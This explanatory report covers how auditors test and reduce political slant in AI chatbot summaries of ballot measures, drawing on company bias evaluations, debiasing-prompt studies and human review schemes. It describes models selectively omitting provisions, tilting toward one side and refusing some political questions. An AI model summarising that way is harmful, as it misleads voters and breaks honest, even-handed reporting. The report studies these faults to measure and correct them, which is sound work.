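It would take about 8,700 people to test one chatbot's summaries of all 14 propositions on California's 2026 ballot for 3-point effects if everyone voted on every measure. If each person could manage only two measures before losing interest, it would take about 61,000. Even if every summary were fair, 14 separate tests would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>).

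Asking each person twice requires fewer participants. They vote after reading the summary, then read a full description and vote again. Suppose that 10% switch from "Yes" to "No" and 7% switch from "No" to "Yes". About 1,500 people would be enough to detect this net change of 3 points. The auditor can also see switches in both directions, which reveals mistakes that cancel out in the total. However, some people will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which hides part of the effect.

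The way an auditor counts undecided voters can also change the result. In the Proposition 58 experiment, the group that read arguments from both sides ended up 39% in favor and 41% opposed, according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *Politics and the English Language at the Ballot Box*. That leaves about 20% undecided. Support is 39% of the whole group but 49% of those who took a side, so the auditor should choose between these measures before seeing any results.

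If people vote differently after reading two different summaries, the choice of text matters, but the difference doesn't show which summary is misleading. To determine that, the auditor needs a reference group. Elmendorf and Spencer's definition of selective information suggests using people who have carefully read a long neutral description. Deliberative polls, which DeliberationBench used, would provide better-informed participants but cost much more.

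### Changing one detail of the request

In a paired-prompt test, an auditor gives a model two requests that differ only in political side and compares the answers. The test doesn't require voters, so the auditor can run thousands of comparisons. Three ways of varying the requests suit ballot measures.

| What changes | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's party | "Republicans on the city council wrote this measure" becomes "Democrats on the city council wrote this measure" | Everything except the sponsor |
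| The user's politics | "I'm a conservative. What does this measure do?" becomes "I'm a progressive. What does this measure do?" | The provisions, their order and the wording |
| The measure's direction | A tax increase that pays for shelters becomes a tax cut that ends the shelter money | The kinds of facts, such as current law, cost and who pays |

Earlier experiments give reasons to try the first two, since both party names and a user's stated politics affected some models' answers.

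A model's answers vary even when the prompt is identical, so one pair proves little. Suppose an auditor requests 100 summaries of the city measure with a Republican sponsor and 100 with a Democratic one, and the tax increase appears in 92 of the first batch and 78 of the second. The difference is 14 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the party label probably matters.

A paired-prompt test can't find slant that appears in every version, for example if a chatbot gave everyone Summary A, so the auditor still has to check each summary against the measure.

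### When the two measures really differ

When a paired prompt reverses a measure, critics can reasonably object to expecting mirror-image sentences, because a fair writer would stress different facts about each version. A tax increase takes money from shoppers, while a tax cut takes it from public services. The objection doesn't apply to the first two kinds of change, because they leave the text of the measure the same.

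Comparing the coverage gap for the two measures avoids most of the problem, since each summary then has its own list of supporters' and opponents' points. Suppose that the average gap is −0.1 for the original city measure and +0.5 for a reversed version that lowers the sales tax, ends the shelter money and creates the business levy. The people who supported the original would now be opponents. The auditor can separate two kinds of slant:

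tilt toward "Yes" = (−0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = +0.2

tilt toward the side that wants the tax and the shelters = (−0.1 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = −0.3

This model's summaries tend to favor whatever is on the ballot, but they favor lower taxes more strongly. Testing the original measure alone would have shown only a slight tilt toward opponents.

A reversal is never perfect. For example, ending a levy that businesses already pay isn't the exact opposite of creating one, because the city has come to rely on the money. A small difference between the two results may therefore be justified, and the auditor should check which facts caused it before calling it slant.

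### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Two AI companies published political-bias tests of their own models in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked a model, from two opposing sides, to argue for a position, write a persuasive essay, evaluate evidence or tell a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views and refusals.

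Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes the grading method. For each pair, the grader chooses between "Response A is better", "Response B is better" and a verdict that the two are similarly helpful. The pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives the last option a probability above 50%.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
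| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison isn't quite equal because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can noticeably affect the result.

The scores also don't measure which side a model favors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94% means about 81 pairs were uneven, and the score would be the same whether all 81 favored one side or split equally.

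Newer Claude models have scored about as high or higher. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 got 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 96%. The update also says that three outside organizations were working on a broader review. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Claude Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories and for attempts to persuade the user, which have little to do with summarizing a law. Small differences between releases may not mean much, because Anthropic changed its grading software when it released Claude Sonnet 5, and older models' scores shifted slightly.

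Anthropic's list of tasks does not include summarizing a text. A model could write equally good essays for and against a sales tax and still leave the tax out of a summary meant to be neutral. The test also uses single questions, mostly about American politics, and weights all topics equally.

The objection about unequal measures also applies to some of these prompts, such as those in which a user asks what research supports a position. If ten good studies support one side and two support the other, a truthful model will give the sides unequal answers and may lose points for it. A perfect score therefore isn't necessarily the right target.

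### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's test comes closer to the problem of selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and charged. GPT-5 thinking, a version of the model that reasons before it answers, graded each response from 0 to 1 for five faults:

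- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting others, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage
- refusing a political question without good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3, another older model, scored 0.138, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common faults. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions, worse on charged ones, and worst on charged liberal ones. A question such as "Is this another tax grab?" would fall between mildly slanted and charged.

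These questions aren't strict pairs. On immigration, the charged liberal question is about children dying while seeking asylum, and the charged conservative question is about using the military at the border. Good answers to the two would contain different facts, so the grader has to decide how much of the difference is justified. The scale is also hard to interpret, because even OpenAI's reference answers don't score 0.

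OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often a voter who asks about politics would get a biased response. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

The 2025 test left out web search, which ChatGPT may use to answer a question about a current measure. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, describes web search as one way ChatGPT improves its answers about elections, but it refers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

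An outside test that also judged the choice of sources had far worse results. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Because the 90% figure covers failures on any of the three standards, the share that failed on bias could be much smaller. Still, a company's low bias score does not guarantee that voters get good answers about an election.

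### Checking the model judge

Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models as judges, which graded their own answers along with those of other models. To check for problems, Anthropic had other models regrade a sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, people agreed with one another 85% of the time.

Much of the 92% agreement could be expected by chance, because most pairs were even-handed. Two judges that each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between the two Claude models. Anthropic calls this moderate agreement and notes the imbalance.

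The judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer argued the requested position and the other only called the issue complex, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. A judge as lenient as GPT-5 could miss the difference between a summary that explains a measure's benefits and one that mentions them vaguely.

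Agreement between models can't show that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. An auditor therefore has to compare the judge model's assessments with people's, and should include both supporters and opponents of the measure.

The auditor could have supporters and opponents rate the same 200 pairs of summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least half of the pairs should be ones the judge flagged, since a random sample would contain too few of them. Suppose the judge agrees with most supporters on 170 pairs (85%) and with most opponents on 130 (65%). Its average agreement of 75% looks acceptable, but the judge is probably better at detecting framing that supporters object to than framing that opponents object to.

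Some checks don't need human raters. The auditor can show the judge each pair in both orders, since a verdict that changes with the order can't be trusted. The auditor can also plant faults in a fair summary of the city measure, for example by deleting the tax increase from one copy and the shelter beds from another. A reliable judge would find both omissions and report that they help opposite sides.

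## Ways to reduce slant and what they achieve

The easiest way to fix a slanted summary is to ask the model for a fairer one. A developer can do this with a standing instruction, and a voter can type the request. Researchers have tested such instructions on news, product reviews, tweets and speeches in Congress, but not on ballot measures.

### Asking for balance

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) introduced FairNews, a collection of news articles grouped into sets. Each set covers one event and includes articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarized the sets, and the researchers scored the summaries on five measures.

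| Measure | What counts as fair |
|---|---|
| Neutralization | Most sentences have a neutral tone |
| Equal fairness | Left, center and right get similar shares of the sentences |
| Ratio fairness | The summary has the same political mix as the articles |
| Entity coverage | People, groups and places that the articles name also appear in the summary |
| Entity sentiment similarity | The summary's tone toward the most frequently named entities matches the articles' tone |

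These goals can conflict. Suppose four of six articles come from the left, one from the center and one from the right. A summary that gives each view a third of its sentences does well on equal fairness but badly on ratio fairness.

Within each model family, a medium-sized model had the best overall balance. All 13 models are well behind the best chatbots of late 2026, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume bigger models are fairer.

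The researchers tried four debiasing prompts on the medium-sized models. One told the model how to summarize fairly, and another gave it the role of a fair summarizer. A third set out steps, such as identifying the different viewpoints and keeping its own opinions out. The last listed each publisher's political leaning. The step-by-step prompt gave the most consistent improvement, while the other three helped some models and hurt others. Having the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several summaries made Llama's summaries more equal, hardly changed Qwen's and made Gemma's worse on most measures.

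None of these methods changed the tone toward named people and groups much. Huang and colleagues suspect that models encode this tone too deeply for a prompt to change, but they didn't test this. The metric also counts keeping an article's hostile tone as fair, so a summary that softened an attack would score worse, even though many readers would welcome the change.

A more worrying result for ballot measures is that the debiasing prompts reduced entity coverage in all three families. The summaries became more balanced in some respects but mentioned fewer of the people and groups in the articles. Entity coverage doesn't measure whether a summary omits provisions, but a developer who adds "be fair" to a prompt should still check that the model isn't leaving more out.

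### Planning and rewriting

A model can also correct itself while answering, without further training. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* tested two ways of doing this on transcripts of 100 videos from the floor of Congress. Five fairly small models wrote 100-word summaries, and a larger model scored them for political neutrality from 1 (extreme bias) to 5 (unbiased).

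In the first method, the model plans before writing by identifying the policy under debate, listing the main arguments for and against it, and choosing a neutral opening. In the second, the model writes a draft, checks it for loaded language and partisan framing, and rewrites it with access to the transcript. The table averages the five models' scores. In the rewriting test, the researchers pushed the models toward a slant in a different way, so those drafts have their own starting score.

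| Condition | Average neutrality |
|---|---|
| Neutral request | 4.24 |
| Slanted request | 1.72 |
| Slanted request, with planning | 4.16 |
| Rewriting test, first draft | 2.47 |
| Rewriting test, final version | 4.49 |

The paper's text gives a score of 2.14 for slanted requests, which doesn't match its results for the five models. The improvement is large with either figure.

However, the study tested these methods only on slant that a prompt had asked for. Most voters just ask what a measure does, and the models already scored 4.24 on neutral requests, which left little room for improvement. The neutrality score also depends on whether a summary endorses partisan views. Summary A of the invented city measure endorses nothing, so it could score well while leaving out the sales tax increase. Asking a model to look for loaded words wouldn't catch the omission either, because Summary A has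 none. The model would need to compare the summary with a list of the measure's provisions.

### Counting before summarizing

People often reason better about "30 out of 100" than about "a 30% probability". Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, tested whether a similar change helps language models. They prompted five models to count how many texts took each side and then write a summary that reflected the count, using sets of eight product reviews and sets of 30 political tweets.

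The gains were small. Adding the instruction to count to a prompt that already asked for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o mini's share of unfair summaries from 55.2% to 51.4% for reviews and from 66.7% to 65.6% for tweets. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, often did worse with the new prompt, and in one example it did not count as instructed.

For every model and prompt, about two-thirds of the tweet summaries were unfair. One possible explanation is that the balance of opinion in the source tweets had little effect on the summaries. A third of the tweet sets were evenly split, a third favored one side by three to one, and a third favored the other side by the same margin. A model that always wrote the same mix of views would match only one of these three kinds of set, so two-thirds of its summaries would be unfair.

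The researchers got the best results when they gave the model the correct counts. A ballot measure summary shouldn't aim to match the balance of opinion, but this result suggests giving the model a checked list of provisions instead of having it make its own.

### A fixed format

A fixed format leaves a model fewer choices. It could require the legal change first, then each side's best argument, with a reference to the measure for every statement about the law and a note of anything left out. For the city measure, the result might be:

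> The sales tax would rise from 8.0% to 8.5% for ten years (provision 1). At least 70% of the new money would go to shelter beds and street cleaning (provisions 2 and 3). The measure would end a levy on large businesses that raises $15 million a year (provision 6). Supporters say the city needs more shelter beds and cleaner streets. Opponents say shoppers would pay more while large businesses would pay less. The measure also includes a grocery exemption (provision 4) and an oversight committee with no veto (provision 5).

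This summary mentions all six provisions in 89 words, so its coverage gap is zero. A summary this short couldn't cover everything in an 11-page amendment, so its last sentence would have to name the subjects it skips.

Researchers have tested parts of this format. The planning prompt for speeches in Congress also started with the policy and the arguments on both sides, and it worked well against requested slant. Stray and colleagues found that people on both sides of an issue generally approved of answers that gave each side a short paragraph. Neither study checked what readers learned.

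Notes about omissions and references to provisions don't appear to have had a similar test. References make it easy to catch an invented claim but don't prevent selective emphasis, since Summary A could correctly cite provisions 2, 4 and 5. An attentive reader could at least see from the references that 1, 3 and 6 are missing. References also need to cover existing law, as the Massachusetts tax initiative showed.

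A note about omissions is useful only if it is specific. Better Utah, an advocacy group, labels the summaries on its bill tracker with a warning that AI can "make mistakes and leave things out". That is true of every summary, so readers can't tell from it what a particular summary omits.

### What a bias warning does

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about political bias more directly. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

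Before the conversation, one group saw no warning. Another group read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, so Democrats read about a right-wing skew and Republicans about a left-wing one. This third group also read about political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

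Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general warning made no detectable difference. The partisan warning reduced the fall to 0.93, and the version with Altman reduced it to 0.86, 28% less than with no warning. With no warning, 34.4% of people gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% with the strongest warning.

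In this experiment, partisan warnings lowered trust and left more people with a mistaken belief. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, but they weren't better at separating good claims from bad ones on any of the study's measures. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

The experiment can't show whether a warning protects people from a slanted answer, because ChatGPT always argued for the economists' consensus. To find out, researchers could show people either Summary A or the fair 89-word version, with or without a warning. A good warning would reduce the false beliefs that come from Summary A without making people doubt the fair version.

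The labels that websites use now are closer to the general warning that had no effect. CalMatters, for example, tells readers of its AI bill summaries that generative AI "can make mistakes". A specific warning, such as "This summary doesn't mention that the sales tax would rise", would probably help more because it supplies the missing fact. But anyone who knows enough to write that warning could put the tax increase in the summary instead.

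### Ballotpedia's rules

Ballotpedia's staff write their own summaries of ballot measures. For statewide measures, the full legal text is the only primary source, according to Ballotpedia's *Our methodology on original summaries of ballot measures*. Writers can consult official titles, budget analyses and campaign statements for context, but the legal text always takes priority. Ballotpedia also writes its own article titles, partly to avoid bias in the official ones.

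A chatbot's developer could adopt much the same rule by giving the model the text of the measure and the laws it changes, but not the official title. That would stop the model from copying a phrase such as "Prohibits citizens from voting" from the title. Ballotpedia's rule is weaker for local measures. When its resources are limited, it may also use the ballot language as a primary source, so a slant in that language could carry over.

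Ballotpedia also handles length well. It offers one sentence on the measure's main provision, a sentence or two on what each vote would do, an overview of one to three paragraphs and, for complicated measures, a detailed section. A chatbot could start with a short answer and offer the rest. But Ballotpedia's published rules don't explain how writers decide which provisions are most important, and they include no test of whether readers understand the measure fairly.

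### Citizens' Initiative Reviews

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 20 to 24 voters, randomly selected to reflect the state's population, spends four or five days on one ballot measure. The panelists question campaigners from both sides and independent experts, then choose the key facts and the best arguments for and against and write them up on one page. The state prints the page in the official voters' pamphlet with a notice that it is not an official position, as Oregon Revised Statutes 250.141 requires.

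*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined survey experiments on 13 reviews in five states between 2010 and 2018. In these experiments, 10,872 voters answered true-or-false questions about the measures. On average, reading a panel's page improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect.

Official voter guides are the most useful comparison because many voters already receive one. People who read only the panel's page answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for people who read only the official guide. In another set of experiments, people who read both got about 60% right, compared with 49% for people who read only the guide. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. This is good evidence that a page of facts followed by arguments from both sides can inform voters, but the gains could come from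 the format, the panel's work, or both.

A panel's page can also change votes. The first panel, in 2010, reviewed a measure for longer minimum sentences and opposed it 21 to 3. *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (Gastil, 2017) reports that reading the panel's page doubled the number of people leaning against the measure, which passed anyway. Gastil also reports that the page improved knowledge, but in the later pooled analysis it was the only one of the 13 that didn't, so it is unclear whether readers learned more about the measure or mostly followed the panel's judgment. A summary that includes fellow voters' verdict may be useful, but it isn't neutral.

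Panels are also expensive. A panel of 24 people working for five days takes 120 person-days, not counting staff and experts. At that rate, covering California's 14 propositions in 2026 would have taken about 1,700. Under Oregon Revised Statutes 250.149, Oregon's commission must determine before each general election whether it has enough money.

### A new author for California's titles

In California, reformers have focused on who writes the official text. A proposed constitutional amendment, SCA 3, would have moved the job from the attorney general to the Legislative Analyst, whose nonpartisan office already analyzes every statewide measure for the voter guide.

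*SCA 3* (2026), an analysis by the Senate Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments, gives both sides' arguments. Supporters, including the California Chamber of Commerce and California Common Cause, wanted to take a partisan official out of the process. The California School Employees Association replied that voters elect the attorney general but not the analyst. The committee's staff also raised the problem that voters use initiatives to get around the legislature, which appoints the analyst.

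The elections committee approved the amendment three to two in April 2026, but it stalled in the appropriations committee in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SCA3*. Similar proposals go back to at least 2008. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SCA 3* (2026) estimated that putting the amendment to voters would cost between $738,000 and $984,000, a small sum by the state's standards, mostly to print and mail six to eight extra pages.

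A 2022 initiative with the same aim would also have required summaries to describe a measure's main changes to the law instead of its "chief purpose and points". The summary on the initiative's own petition, which state law requires the attorney general to prepare, is a small example of the problem. Ballotpedia's *California Legislative Analyst to Write Ballot Measure Titles and Summaries Initiative (2022)* reproduces this summary, which describes the initiative as taking power from the "elected" attorney general and giving it to an analyst "appointed" by a legislative committee. Both words are accurate and support the opponents' main argument, but a supporter could just as accurately have written "partisan" and "nonpartisan".

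Nobody has shown how much slant the change would remove. The analyst's office described Proposition 39 more clearly than the attorney general did, but that is one case. Elmendorf and Spencer's study was too small to settle whether attorneys general favor their own party. To test the idea without changing the constitution, researchers could ask the analyst's office to write titles for past measures, then compare what voters learn from those titles and from the originals.

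### Utah's resolution on AI summaries

The Utah Legislature's *Resolution Encouraging Innovation in Legislative Analysis and Information Services* (2026) would have encouraged legislative staff to use AI to make bill analyses clearer, as long as they preserved "human oversight" and "analytical integrity". It didn't define either term or mention slant.

A Senate committee backed the resolution 3 to 1 on March 4, with five members not voting (Utah State Senate, 2026). Two days later the Senate struck the resolution's enacting clause and filed it (FastDemocracy, 2026), so the legislature never adopted it.

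Citizen Portal's *Senate Judiciary Committee backs resolution encouraging cautious use of AI* (2026) reports that the legislature's research office had already tried an AI summary tool. When the committee's chair asked about accuracy, the sponsor replied that someone would check for "incorrect facts". An AI system wrote this article and got the resolution's number wrong, so the quotation needs to be checked against the recording. If the quotation is accurate, the planned review would have caught an invented tax rate but approved Summary A.

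### Human review and automatic checks

These remedies differ in what they cost and in who decides which facts matter.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who decides what matters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model checks its own draft | Two more steps for each answer | The model and the author of its instructions | Works against requested slant; untested on neutral requests |
| A program compares each answer with a list of provisions | Expert time to write the list, then very little per answer | The authors of the list | No test on ballot measures |
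| Staff write the summary under published rules | Staff time for each measure | Editors | No published test of slant |
| A citizens' panel writes it | Up to 24 people for five days | Randomly selected voters | Small gains in knowledge |
| A nonpartisan office writes the official title | Up to $984,000 for the vote on the change, then staff time | An appointed official | No direct test |

Human review works well when everyone reads the same text, such as an official title, because one careful check is enough however many people vote. A chatbot may write a new answer for every voter, and reviewing 100,000 summaries at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Better Utah has a smaller version of this problem and labels some of its summaries as not yet reviewed by staff.

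Automatic checks can cover every answer, but someone has to decide what they look for. If a developer leaves that decision to the model, nobody outside can see why the grocery exemption counted for more than the business levy. It would be better for people to write the list of provisions once per measure and for a program to compare each answer with it. California's 2026 ballot would have needed 14 lists. Reviewers could then spend their time on the answers that fail and on a random sample of those that pass.
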